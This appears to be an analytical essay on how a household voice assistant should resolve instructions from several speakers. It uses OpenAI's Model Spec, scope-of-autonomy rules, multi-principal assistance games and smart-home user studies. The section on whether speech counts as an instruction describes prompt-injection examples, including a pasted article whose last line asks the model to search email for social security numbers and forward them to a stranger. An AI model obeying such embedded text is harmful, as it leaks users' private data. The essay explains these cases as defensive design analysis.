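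The model collects every instruction that might be relevant and gives each one the level of the message or section it came from. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. It should follow the rest.

The model is also supposed to resist arguments about what an instruction means when they come from someone with less authority than whoever gave it. If the developer allows only Ana to make purchases, Tom can't change that by arguing that the developer would make an exception for party guests.

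Developers can also protect the evidence of who is speaking, because the application, not the model, sets each message's role. A developer could put the voice recognition result in a developer message, where nobody in the kitchen can alter it by talking. Writing the name into the user message is riskier, because if the transcript marks speakers with "Ana says", Tom might produce nearly the same text by saying those words aloud.

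### When two people share the user level

When Ana and Ben share the user role, the ranking of roles can't settle a dispute between them, so the order in which they speak decides it.

Let $L(i)$ be the authority level of instruction $i$, with a larger number for a higher level, and let $t(i)$ be its position in the conversation. If instructions $i$ and $j$ conflict, and neither looks like a mistake, then $i$ prevails when

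$$L(i) > L(j) \quad \text{or} \quad \big(L(i) = L(j) \ \text{and} \ t(i) > t(j)\big)$$

The formula has a term for the level and a term for the time, but none for the speaker.

Following the latest instruction is sensible when only one person is giving them. If Ana asks for a red banner and then for a blue one, she has changed her mind, and the assistant should order the blue one. But if Ana asks for the banner and Ben then says "cancel everything for Saturday, we're going to my mother's", the rule favours Ben because he spoke last, even though Ana hasn't changed her mind. Each can keep reversing the other until the shop sends the parcel, so what arrives on Saturday depends on who gave the last instruction before then.

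Under the replacement rule, a later message can replace an earlier one by contradicting it or by making it irrelevant, for instance by changing the subject. When the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject or is following up, OpenAI tells it to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, using common sense and the time between messages. That is a good guess with a single user, but it could go wrong when someone new joins. For example, Ana asks for one banner, and a moment later Ben, who has been looking at the oven, says "make it two". Ben may want two minutes on the timer, but under OpenAI's guidance the assistant would lean towards two banners.

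As a safeguard, OpenAI asks the model to look beyond an instruction's literal wording to its purpose, and to be especially careful when a new instruction doesn't fit what the user seemed to want or its source is unclear. In those cases the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. Both conditions are met when a different voice orders the model to cancel the party two minutes after Ana carefully planned it.

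So a model that follows the Spec probably wouldn't cancel at once. But it is supposed to ask "the user" for confirmation, which here could mean either Ana or Ben. If it asks aloud, Ben can confirm his own instruction, and he would also learn that there is something to cancel. A message to Ana's phone would avoid both problems, if the developer has given the assistant a way to send one.

The developer could prevent most of this with a one-sentence instruction, such as "only the person who placed an order may cancel it". That instruction would take priority over anything Ana or Ben says, so neither would gain an advantage by speaking last. But the assistant would have to know who is speaking, and voice recognition can get that wrong.

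### Whether speech counts as an instruction at all

In OpenAI's scheme, quoted text, file attachments, tool results and "multimodal data" have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. This is meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides commands in material that the model will read. In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page includes a request that language models put a particular link in their answers. The model should read the page and leave out the link.

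Audio is multimodal data under the Spec's definition of a message, and by default only instructions in unquoted plain text count. Read literally, these rules would give Ana's spoken requests no authority, since they reach the device as audio.

OpenAI must intend some speech to count as instructions, because it sells products that people control by voice. In its June 2025 release notes, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's voice mode would keep translating between two languages until the user told it to stop. Its example was a diner in Brazil who speaks English to a waiter who answers in Portuguese. If the diner says "stop translating", the assistant should obey, but if the waiter says the same thing in Portuguese, the assistant should presumably translate it, even though both voices reach it through the same microphone. This approach is workable for two speakers, but it requires the diner to set up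 the task in advance and each person to keep to one language.

A kitchen assistant can get around the literal rule in several ways, with very different results for newcomers. The simplest is to transcribe the speech and pass it to the model as an ordinary user message. Ana's requests then have user-level authority, but so does any other speech the device mistakes for a request, including Ben's remarks to Mia and a line from a television advertisement.

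Alternatively, the developer can use a plain-text instruction to give authority to some of the audio. OpenAI allows this, and the authority can be narrow. In OpenAI's example, a shop's developer includes a customer's quoted communication preferences and tells the model to use them for style but ignore anything that would affect the substance. In the note, the customer asks for a thank-you line at the end of every answer and for any shipping discount they want. The model should include the line and refuse the discount. The developer of a kitchen assistant could similarly tell the model to treat speakers with enrolled voices as users, and to let unfamiliar speakers choose music and set timers but treat anything else they say as information.

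A developer might also leave the model to infer which speech has authority. OpenAI already accepts something like this for tool results. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally wants it to respect the instructions in the project's README file, even without mentioning them. For such cases the model should

- ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task
- follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk
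- ask when the user might have intended an instruction but it could do serious damage
- otherwise make its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

OpenAI wrote this for files and web pages, but it works fairly well for Ben as long as he is contributing to Ana's task. If Ana asks what toppings everybody wants and Ben says "mushrooms", she clearly intended his answer to count, and getting the pizza wrong would do little harm. It works badly for Tom's music request, which has nothing to do with Ana's order, because an assistant that treated him like a web page would ignore him.

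Instructions are even harder to attribute when users paste somebody else's text into a message without quotation marks. OpenAI asks the model to work out where that text begins and treat it as quoted. In its example, a user pastes an article on productivity, and the last line asks the model to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The model should summarise the article and ask whether the user meant that line.

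Diarization errors can create the same kind of message by accident. If the software runs two speakers together, the model might receive a single request to order forty candles and cancel the banner, when Ana said the first half and Ben the second. The request to forward private data stands out because it is strange, but cancelling a banner is an ordinary thing for Ana to want, so nothing in the text would suggest that someone else had spoken. The model could detect the error only if the audio software passed on some sign that the voice had changed.

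### Changing a task that is already under way

Once an assistant can spend money or send messages, people need to know what it will do without asking. OpenAI requires a *scope of autonomy*, an agreement between the assistant and the user about which steps the assistant may take, what they may cost, and when it must stop and ask. Some scopes are part of a product's design, and the assistant can negotiate others. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget, a particular hotel area, the user's saved travel account and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for approval before it books anything.

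Ana's order could work in the same way. Suppose she has agreed that the assistant may spend up to $80 on decorations with her saved card at one party shop, and must finish by ten that evening. OpenAI suggests recording such terms in a fixed format, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can check them.

The assistant must then keep strictly to these terms, even if going further would seem to be in the user's interest, unless "the original user or developer" approves a change. This is Ana's strongest protection. If Ben asks for a $150 balloon arch, the assistant needs Ana's approval, even if Ben spoke last.

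The word "original" is the strongest hint in the rules on instructions that two users might be different people, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had households in mind. The same passage covers assistants that hand work to other programs, which must all respect the same scope, and "original" may only be there to distinguish the person who started the chain from the programs further along. Developers would also be unwise to rely on a single phrase in a document that OpenAI has since rewritten.

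Even if the phrase refers to Ana, it protects only the terms of the agreement, not the choices within them. If Ben asks for green candles instead of white ones at the same price, the assistant still spends no more than $80, uses the same shop and meets the same deadline. This doesn't require a change of scope, so the ordinary rule about later instructions applies. The more loosely Ana described what she wanted, the more Ben can change without her approval.

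It also doesn't stop a newcomer from starting a new task. Mia's costume is a separate task from the decorations order, so it needs its own scope, and OpenAI describes a scope as an understanding between the assistant and "the user". If Mia counts as a user, she could agree to a scope herself and charge the costume to Ana's card. Something else has to prevent that, such as a purchase setting or a developer instruction about whose money it is.

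Ben's attempt to cancel everything is the most awkward case because two rules conflict. The rule on later instructions favours Ben, but the scope rule arguably favours Ana, since abandoning the task is about as large a change to it as anyone could make. Both are root-level rules, and OpenAI's instruction for a conflict between root-level principles is to do nothing. Doing nothing gives Ben what he wants if the assistant hasn't yet placed the order, but leaves the order in place, as Ana wants, if it has.

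The scope rule applies "subject to the chain of command", which can be read in two ways. The more natural reading is that a scope cannot override OpenAI's or the developer's rules, and that the phrase does not concern a second person at the user's own level. But the chain of command also includes the rule on later instructions, so the phrase could mean that Ben's later instruction takes precedence, in which case the two rules do not conflict.

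OpenAI doesn't specify who in a room may tell the assistant to stop. It does want every scope to have a time limit after which the assistant stops acting, and any program the assistant delegates work to must respect later requests to stop. There is a good case for letting almost anyone at least pause the assistant, because a pause is usually easy to undo and a person who shouts "stop" may have noticed something the account holder hasn't. But a pause can do harm, for example if the shop's last delivery slot closes in ten minutes and the order misses it.

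Under the rule on side effects, the model should prefer actions it can easily reverse and avoid unpleasant surprises. In a case like this, the assistant might put the decorations in a basket, hold the delivery slot and wait for Ana. In the October 2026 rewrite, OpenAI moved this rule from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. It might make a difference in a shared home, because if any speaker counts as the user, Ben can now say "just do it, don't bother checking" and override a precaution that was protecting Ana.

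### Interests without authority

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models interpreting an instruction should consider the likely goals and preferences of everyone with a stake in it, including third parties. They should also prefer methods that disrupt as little as possible for the user "as well as non-users". If Ana asks for the party playlist at full volume while Tom is on the phone beside the speaker, the assistant has grounds to suggest waiting a minute even though Tom has given no instruction, but Ana can still insist.

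These interests should shape how the assistant carries out its task, but OpenAI doesn't want them to become tasks of their own. In its example, a user is having difficulties with a colleague or friend. The model may suggest ways to approach that person, but it must never contact them itself to fix the problem. If Ana and Ben start arguing about Saturday, the assistant shouldn't text Ben's mother to rearrange the visit, even if that would make all of them happier. The Spec has separate rules against harm, and no user can switch them off.

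The 2026 rewrite puts more weight on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Ben's arrival is one of those situations. Newsroom America reports a new subsection, headed "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people want. The rewrite also adds a default about following relevant social norms. Most people know without being told that they shouldn't discuss a surprise party in front of the person it is for, and a model that applied this norm would get Ana's case right without a rule about newcomers.

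Norms are less useful when people disagree about them. Some couples treat every order on a joint account as a joint decision. In others, each person would be annoyed if the other cancelled something without asking. After a few hours of conversation, an assistant may not know which kind of household it is in. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new text warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the choice away from them. The model should raise considerations the person may have missed, then leave the decision to them. This is good advice for a single user, but it doesn't settle which of two users gets to decide.

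Mowshowitz's main criticism of the rewrite applies here too. He thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. An example where two people with equal standing want opposite things would be much more useful than another one where a user tries to trick a shop's chatbot.

Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. According to Mowshowitz, it emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec still consists of principles and rules of action. He thinks the rewrite has, if anything, widened the gap. The difference matters most when no rule covers the situation. A model trained mainly on rules needs to establish which instruction is in force before it can answer Ben, while one trained mainly for good character could start from how a tactful person would behave in that kitchen. Such a person would be unlikely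 to cancel Ana's party just because Ben spoke last.

But relying on tact has drawbacks too. Two tactful people might handle Ben differently, and Ana can't check a model's character before she trusts it with a secret. With a published rule, she at least knows what to expect, even if she doesn't like it. And whether a model is guided by character or by rules, somebody still has to tell it who owns the credit card.

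### Three ways to treat a newcomer

The Spec's rules can be read in at least three ways when Ben, Mia or Tom speaks to the assistant. The speaker could become a new user, a source of information, or someone to whom Ana or the developer has delegated authority. The same remarks lead to different results under each reading.

| Remark | New user | Source of information | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
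| Tom: "Play some music" | Plays it | Ignores it as unrelated to Ana's task | Plays it if guests may choose music |
| Ben: "Set a timer for ten minutes" | Sets it | Ignores it as unrelated | Sets it if members of the household may |
| Ben: "Cancel the banner" | Cancels it, or asks first | Tells Ana that he wants it cancelled | Refuses, unless Ana has let him change her orders |
| Mia: "We've already got candles" | Takes it into account | Takes it into account, perhaps checking with Ana | Takes it into account, perhaps checking with Ana |

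The case for treating a newcomer as a new user begins with OpenAI's definition of a user as somebody who uses one of its products or an application that another company has built on its models. The definition doesn't mention owning the account, setting up the device or starting the conversation. Ben fits it as soon as he asks for a timer, and so does Tom. Treating newcomers as users also suits a product sold for the whole household, and it needs no voice recognition, so someone whose voice has changed because of a cold can still use the kitchen timer.

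Its weakness is the one that Ben's cancellation exposed. When people want incompatible things, the outcome depends on who speaks last.

Treating newcomers as sources of information is much safer for the person who started the task. The assistant treats the waiter this way in the translation example, and the approach matches OpenAI's advice that developers mark off untrusted material. The new Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk, according to Mowshowitz. A visitor who talks an assistant into opening the door would be an example. This approach also limits the damage when the device mistakes background conversation for a request, because a stray remark can't place an order.

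The drawback is that nobody else can use the assistant while Ana has a conversation open, which would be reasonable for a dictation program but absurd for a kitchen speaker. The protection is also incomplete, because information can have the same effect as a command. If Mia mentions that there are already forty candles in the cupboard, a sensible assistant will hesitate to buy forty more. If Ben wanted to stop the order, saying "we've already got candles" might work better than "cancel the candles". People without authority can therefore still influence the assistant, which has to judge whether what they say is true and whether to check it with Ana.

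Delegated authority comes closest to how people share other things. A house guest may use the kettle but not redecorate, and a teenager may borrow the car on Fridays. The Spec allows this kind of sharing. Developers can give limited authority to particular material, as in the example of the thank-you line, and users can do the same within the developer's limits. Ana could say "Ben can pick the food, but check with me before you buy anything". Apple in effect already delegates authority to guests on its HomePod speakers, who can use music and timers but not messages.

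Somebody has to delegate authority, and that can be difficult. Ana didn't know that Tom would ask for the shopping list, and few people would want to write a policy for their own household. When nobody has delegated authority, the assistant must guess what Ana would have allowed. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec now warns the model not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. So Ana can't give Ben a power that the developer has withheld from her, and an assistant that may not buy alcohol for Mia may not ask another program to buy it either.

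It is also unfair if all authority in the home comes from Ana. Ben then needs her permission to use a device in his own kitchen, perhaps only because she set it up. This may never come up in a happy household, but it gives the account holder a means of control in an unhappy one. A developer can reduce the problem by directly giving each enrolled adult authority over their own calendar and reminders, without letting Ana withdraw it.

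It is probably best to give a status to each request instead of each person. Ben can be a user when he sets a timer, a source of information when Ana asks whether he eats olives, and her delegate when she lets him choose the pizza. None of these roles gives him authority over her banner. This takes more work than applying one view to everybody, because the assistant has to connect each remark to a task and remember whose task it is. But it avoids the worst results in the table by letting Tom have his music without Ana losing her party.

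Under OpenAI's ranking, a developer can set this up because developer instructions outrank anything said in the kitchen. A few sentences would cover most cases: anyone may start a low-risk task, only the person who started a task may change or cancel it, anyone may pause it, and purchases need a recognised adult. If the developer writes nothing and passes every voice to the model as an ordinary user message, the model treats the newcomer as a full user by default, and Ana has to rely on it to detect that something is odd.

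## Resolving conflicting instructions from people in the same home

The assistant can settle many disputes by working out whose task is involved. Ana ordered the banner, so Ben can't cancel it. But some things in a home are shared. Suppose Ana has told the assistant to keep the kitchen at 19 degrees Celsius, and an hour later Ben comes in and asks for 22. Both are enrolled adults who live there.

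Some apparent conflicts disappear once people know the same facts. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) describes a household robot that one person has told to keep the kitchen counter clear because the sealant is fresh. Someone who doesn't know this asks it to put the groceries there. The robot only has to mention the sealant. Ana and Ben's conflict is harder to resolve, because Ben will probably still want 22 degrees after hearing that Ana wants 19.

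### Five possible rules

The simplest rule is to follow the most recent instruction, which is how OpenAI's Model Spec treats conflicting messages of equal rank. This requires no voice recognition, and an ordinary thermostat dial works the same way. But the rule favors whoever keeps asking, and it is a poor one for anything that people can't easily undo.

If the account holder's instruction takes priority instead, Ana gets her 19 degrees every time. Everyone can predict the result, and the assistant only has to recognise one voice. But the rule fails when the account holder has no better claim than anyone else, for example if Ben pays the gas bill.

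A third approach gives people authority over some types of action and not others. Anyone may play music, for example, but only adults may buy things. This works well for Tom and Mia but doesn't help with the heating, because Ana and Ben both have permission to change it, and the approach doesn't determine whose instruction to follow when they disagree.

For expensive or permanent actions, the assistant could require everyone to agree. That seems right for a $2,000 sofa, but it gives each person a veto, which favours whoever wants nothing to happen, and doing nothing is sometimes more expensive. If a pipe is leaking and Ana and Ben prefer different plumbers, the assistant couldn't call either one. The rule would also prevent the assistant from helping Ana plan a surprise party for Ben, because he would have to approve it.

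Finally, the assistant can ask the people involved. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, comes close to requiring this. When one person's request affects somebody else, the robot has to name the people affected and propose a compromise, an order for taking turns, or a refusal. Just carrying out the request counts as a failure. In one example, A has asked for scissors, and B picks up the only pair just before the robot reaches it. The robot should tell B that A asked for the scissors.

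Telling people about a conflict is useful even when it doesn't change the outcome. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021) points out that people may be confused when a smart home rejects their command in favour of someone else's. But asking people what they want only collects information, so if Ana repeats that she wants 19 degrees and Ben repeats that he wants 22, the assistant still needs a rule for choosing between them.

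### Adding up what people want

One way to reach a compromise is to estimate how much each person likes each option and choose the one with the highest total. The weighted sum of Yang and colleagues does this within the limits of a written policy. For Ana and Ben, the assistant would choose the permitted setting $a$ with the highest value of

$$w_A \, U_A(a) + w_B \, U_B(a)$$

Here $U_A(a)$ and $U_B(a)$ measure how well the setting suits Ana and Ben, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their weights, which can't be negative.

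The assistant applies the policy first and uses the weighted sum only to settle conflicts between people of equal rank. If the policy ranks Ana above Ben on heating, the assistant has to choose 19 degrees, however cold Ben is and whatever the weights are.

Suppose that Ana and Ben do have equal rank, and that these are their utilities:

| Setting | Ana | Ben | Total, equal weights | Total, Ana's weight doubled |
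|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees | 10 | 3 | 13 | 23 |
| 21 degrees | 7 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| 22 degrees | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 |

With equal weights, the assistant chooses 21, which is neither person's favourite but suits both fairly well. If Ana's weight is twice Ben's, it chooses 19. But with Ben's weight fixed at 1, the assistant chooses 21 for any weight on Ana between 2/3 and 5/3, so whoever sets the weights only has to get them roughly right.

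It is much less clear who should set the weights. Yang and colleagues fix them in advance for their tests and leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work. In a home, the developer could set the weights, most likely to equal values. Ana could set them in an app, but she could give herself the larger one. The couple could choose them together, though if they can agree on weights, they can probably agree on a temperature. If nobody sets them, each compromise the language model proposes will in effect use weights that nobody can check. Equal weights for the adults who live there seem the best default, mainly because the developer has no justification for any other choice.

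The utilities are also a problem, because people don't rate temperatures in points. The assistant has to infer the numbers from remarks such as "I'm freezing" or from people's past choices. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) recommends finding out how flexible each resident is, because strict preferences call for a different solution from flexible ones. Ana and Ben are both fairly flexible. She loses 3 points by going from 19 to 21, and he loses 2 by going from 22 to 21. If either of them hated 21, compromising on it would be a bad idea.

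### When exaggerating pays

Any method that depends on how strongly people feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ben tells the assistant that 21 degrees is useless to him, and it records his utility as 0 instead of 8. With equal weights, the totals become 13, 7 and 14, and the assistant chooses 22 degrees. Ben's true utility rises from 8 to 10, while Ana's falls from 7 to 4.

Ana can also misreport her preferences. If Ben is honest and she reports 10, 0 and 0 for 19, 21 and 22, the totals are 13, 8 and 10, and she gets 19. If both report that only their favourite has any value, 19 and 22 tie at 10 points each and 21 gets none. A coin toss between them would give Ana 7 points on average and Ben 6.5. If both had told the truth, 21 would have won, giving Ana 7 and Ben 8, so when both lie, Ana gains nothing and Ben is worse off.

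Two obvious fixes don't stop Ben's lie from working. Ana's true utilities add up to 21 points, as do Ben's, so the assistant could rescale every report to that total. But this would raise the 10 points for 22 degrees in Ben's false report to about 16, making the lie work even better. The assistant could also choose the setting that gives the worse-off person the most points. That setting is 21 degrees if both are honest, but Ben's lie again changes it to 22.

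*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a general version of this problem. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person without knowing at first what that person wants. The person benefits from being understood, so they have an incentive to teach the robot honestly. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot helps several people by trying to maximise some combination of their payoffs, such as the sum. Each person therefore has a reason to influence what the robot learns in their own favour.

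Their main negative result comes from voting theory. They call a method *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a method that has to work for any preferences and leaves nothing to chance can be straightforward only if it limits the result to two options or lets one person decide. Any other such method gives somebody, in some situation, a reason to act strategically. If the assistant offers only 19 and 22 and the household votes, nobody can do better than voting for the one they prefer. If Ana always decides, she has no reason to lie, and Ben's lies achieve nothing.

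The theorem therefore gives a reason other than ownership to give the account holder priority. That priority rule is one of the few that nobody can manipulate by misreporting what they want.

Methods that use chance can also be straightforward, but only if they choose at random among similar rules. For example, the assistant could toss a coin each evening to decide whether Ana or Ben chooses the temperature. Both then do best by stating their true preference, because a person's choice counts only when they win the toss. But they never get 21 degrees, and the average total is 13.5 points instead of 15.

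However, the theorem no longer applies if preferences are restricted in certain ways. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), mentions two well-known restrictions. One is that preferences have a single peak, meaning that each person has one favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it. The paper sets this case aside because the tasks people demonstrate to robots often have several good solutions, but the restriction fits heating well. The household can fix a default of, say, 21 degrees in advance, and the assistant can then choose the middle value of Ana's favourite, Ben's favourite and the default. If Ana wants 19 degrees and Ben wants 22, the assistant chooses 21. If Ben claims to want 26, the result is still 21, so he gains nothing. This is probably the best simple rule for two people and a thermostat, though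 it ignores how strongly they feel. Whoever sets the default also has a lot of power, since a default of 19 or less would always give Ana her way.

The second restriction is that people can pay. In the best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss they cause the others. Ana would have 10 points without Ben but has 7 at 21 degrees, so Ben pays the equivalent of 3 points and keeps 5. If he lies and gets 22 degrees, Ana loses 6 points, so he pays the equivalent of 6 and keeps only 4, which means he no longer gains by lying. The money can't go to Ana, because she would then have a reason to exaggerate her losses. It would have to leave the household, and few couples would want that every time they disagreed about the heating.

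Fickinger and colleagues prefer a different solution, in which people show what they want by doing it. Ana runs the heating for some evenings and Ben for others, and the assistant learns from what they choose. If Ben chooses 26 degrees to mislead it, he has to sit in a kitchen at that temperature. In the follow-up, the researchers calculate how much this helps in a vote among three people with three options. When voters only announce their choice, a third of the possible preferences give a voter some opportunity to manipulate the result. When each voter also has to live with their own choice, and cares about it as much as the final result, the share falls to a ninth.

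They also prove that people have no incentive to lie if they care enough about their own turn. When utilities are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, a weight on one's own turn of more than $M$ times the weight on the robot's later action is enough, because lying then loses more utility than it could gain. On the ten-point scale used here, Ben would have to care more than ten times as much about his trial evenings as about everything the assistant does afterwards, which is unlikely if the trial lasts a week and the heating season lasts months.

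Demonstrations also show only each person's favourite. If Ana always chooses 19 on her evenings and Ben always chooses 22 on his, the assistant never learns that both would be fairly happy with 21. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that learns only each person's favourite can keep making the same mistake indefinitely. They propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't already chosen it. On her second evening, Ana would have to pick something other than 19, and she would pick 21. The assistant would then have both rankings, though it still wouldn't have a measure of how strongly either of them feels.

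These results show what self-interested people could gain by misleading an assistant, but not how often couples would try it. In the researchers' experiment, a computer program worked out the best misleading demonstrations in a small grid world. Even there, lying helped when the partner's goals clashed with the demonstrator's, but honesty was best when their goals were compatible. Still, people at home can exaggerate without much calculation, as they do when they say they are freezing but are only slightly cold.

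### What households say they want

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed survey, of 425 US adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant decided whether six kinds of people should be able to do one of 22 actions, such as playing music or seeing whether a door is locked, always, sometimes or never. Answers depended heavily on the person's relationship to the participant. The table gives the share of "always" answers, averaged across actions, for five of the six kinds of people.

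| Person | Should always have access |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 93.5% |
| Visiting family member | 18.1% |
| Babysitter | 10.3% |
| Child aged 8 | 8.3% |
| Neighbour | 0.7% |

For the sixth, a 16-year-old, participants were more permissive than for the younger child on 12 of the 17 actions they considered for both.

Participants' answers also depended on the action, even within one device. Averaged over the six relationships, 32.5% of participants would never let the person play music through a voice assistant, and 59.7% would never let them order things online. For online orders, 78.9% said only a spouse should always be able to place them, but 84.2% would accept one from somebody else with explicit permission.

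Some people who wanted their spouse to have full access also worried that a mistaken refusal would cause an argument. One wrote, "I would not want my spouse to think I did not trust them."

The answers are hypothetical, and some participants had never used such devices. Only about 19 of the 425 participants judged each of the 22 actions, so the figures for single actions are rough. He and colleagues also suggest that people who are at home should be able to adjust the temperature, but the only heating item among the 22 actions was a temperature log. A more fundamental limitation is that they asked who should have access, and participants typically said that both members of a couple should. That is a good reason to reject a product that treats Ben as a guest, but the findings don't show whose instruction the assistant should follow when two fully authorised people disagree about the temperature.

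### What households do

In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) tested whether people would use controls on who can operate their smart home devices. Seven households in the Seattle area, with 19 active participants, tried an app for about a month. The app could limit a device to certain people, to people at home or in the same room, or to times when an authorised person was nearby. Someone without permission could press a button to request it from a person with more authority.

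Most households tried the limits for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive setting. Only one group of roommates kept any limits, on the lights in their own bedrooms, and none of them ever tried to switch on another's light. The main reason people gave for dropping the limits was that they trusted each other. Many also wanted to turn off forgotten lights from elsewhere, which the limits would have prevented. With so few limits left, people presumably had little use for the button for requesting permission.

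Complexity was another obstacle. Participants asked for limits that could differ from person to person, so the app had to offer three options per device for each user instead of three per device. One family owned fourteen devices, so with four users it would have 168 options instead of 42. In another home, a mother-in-law used an Amazon Echo instead of installing the app, which bypassed the app's controls.

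This is fairly good evidence that cooperative households won't maintain detailed permissions, but weak evidence about other households. Zeng and Roesner recruited through advertisements aimed at smart-home enthusiasts, deliberately left out abusive relationships, and let participants choose their own devices, which were mostly lights and sensors. Other research has found more friction. According to Zeng and Roesner, *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) describes disagreements over thermostats and reports that technically confident residents have more access to devices, know more about what others are doing with them and can restrict what others do.

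More recently, researchers have begun to study whether software should settle such disagreements. Lee and colleagues had 12 adults use a language-model system to plan a week for three invented people with clashing preferences. In one scenario, the three were housemates sharing a heating system. Ten participants thought resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI, largely because keeping track of everyone's wishes is tiring. But seven ran into failures such as forgotten preferences or inconsistent decisions. One complained that the system sometimes favoured their own preferences and sometimes their roommate's: "This unpredictability makes it hard to work with or plan around." Several wanted to see which preferences the system had considered and to check its choices before accepting them.

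The housemates were invented, so no participant had to live with someone whose request had been overruled. Participants may therefore have been more enthusiastic about the record-keeping than about the decision itself. Predictability isn't enough on its own either. The rule in the study's care-home scenario was to settle conflicts in alphabetical order of residents' names, so Ana would always win against Ben, and he would be unlikely to find that fair.

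*Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) describes a trial with four members of a real family. At midnight, the child asked for something playful and noisy, one adult wanted to celebrate, another wanted advice or some quiet, and an older relative wanted the television, lights and music off. The researchers report that their assistant dealt with the conflict in less than a minute. A trial with one family on one night is limited evidence, and whether all four people accepted the answer matters more than how quickly the assistant gave it.

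*COMMET* (2025) deals directly with newcomers, since one of its four types of conflict occurs when someone tries to give a command to a home robot that is busy with another person's task. The system shows a language model five earlier cases from "the user", along with how urgent the situation is, and the model picks the response that this user would probably prefer. The method can adapt to different homes without anyone filling in a settings page. But it learns from the person whose task is under way, so in Ana's kitchen it would handle Ben's interruptions the way Ana prefers.

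### Action, relationship or presence

The surveys suggest that all three factors should affect permission, but the action is the easiest for an assistant to use because the assistant always knows what somebody has asked for, even when it can't tell who is speaking. It can let anyone turn on a light and let nobody delete the door lock's log. Weijia He and colleagues found close to a consensus on both.

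Relationships explain more of people's answers, but an assistant may recognise Ben's voice without knowing whether he is Ana's husband, her lodger or her ex-partner, and relationships change without anyone updating the settings. Even the right label can be too broad. A study by He and colleagues found that participants treated babysitters and visiting relatives similarly overall, but were more willing to let a babysitter watch live video because it would help with looking after the children. Age, too, influenced 78.1% of participants on average, though some explained that they really cared about whether the person was responsible and could use the device. So it seems better for the household to grant a few permissions to named people than for the assistant to infer them from relationships.

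Presence works well for things that everyone in a room shares. The people in the kitchen feel the cold, which is a good reason to listen to Ben and ignore a housemate adjusting the heating from the office. One couple in Zeng and Roesner's study wanted this kind of limit for their speaker because one of them had accidentally changed what it was playing while out of the room or the house, but they didn't want it for lights. Presence should therefore determine who controls the music and the temperature, with exceptions for safety and saving energy, such as turning off a heater left on.

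A voice assistant can usually infer from a spoken request alone that the speaker is nearby, but this inference isn't completely reliable. For example, He and colleagues mention a Burger King television commercial that made Google's speakers read out an encyclopedia entry about a hamburger, and they warn that a burglar could shout a command through a cracked window.

The presence of other people is harder to interpret, because the 43.6% of participants to whom it mattered disagreed about its effect. Some would allow more when they were at home because they could supervise, while others would allow less because anyone who needed something could ask them. An assistant shouldn't conclude from Ana's silence that she approves of what Tom is doing.

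### Whether the account holder should prevail

One reason to give the account holder the last word is that everybody can know the rule before a dispute starts, a predictability that the participants in Lee and colleagues' study clearly missed having. Ana also accepted the terms of service, and she has to sort things out if the assistant orders the wrong thing. She pays for the orders too, so letting Ben overrule her would allow him to spend her money. Finally, it follows from the voting theorem that nobody can manipulate the rule by exaggerating.

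The main objection to giving the account holder priority is that this is often just the person who happened to install the device. *Enabling Multi-User Controls in Smart Home Devices* (2017) notes that one family member typically buys a device and registers it to their own account, though the whole home shares it. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, distinguish "pilot users", who bring new functions into a smart home, from "passenger users", who don't. Those who configure the devices often end up with more control. Giving them priority in disputes would grant them authority on the basis of their technical interest.

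One person can limit another's control of a shared home without any ill will. After her husband accidentally paired some devices several times, one woman in Zeng and Roesner's study gave him the child's level of access, which stopped him from changing rooms or permissions. In the slides for a talk on *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people control their smart homes, a participant explains that if he adds a routine in one manufacturer's app, his wife can't change it. *Control in Context* recommends making it easier to move between different ways of controlling a home.

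Defenders can reply that Ben is free to become a joint administrator. That is a good answer if he can do it without Ana's help, but on many products the existing owner has to invite him. Defenders can also point out that happy couples will rarely need the rule, since they sort things out by talking. This is true, and Zeng and Roesner's results support it, but it weakens the case for the rule as much as it weakens the objection. If the rule matters only when trust has failed, it will mostly be used in homes where one person's control is most worrying, including those where the account holder is abusive.

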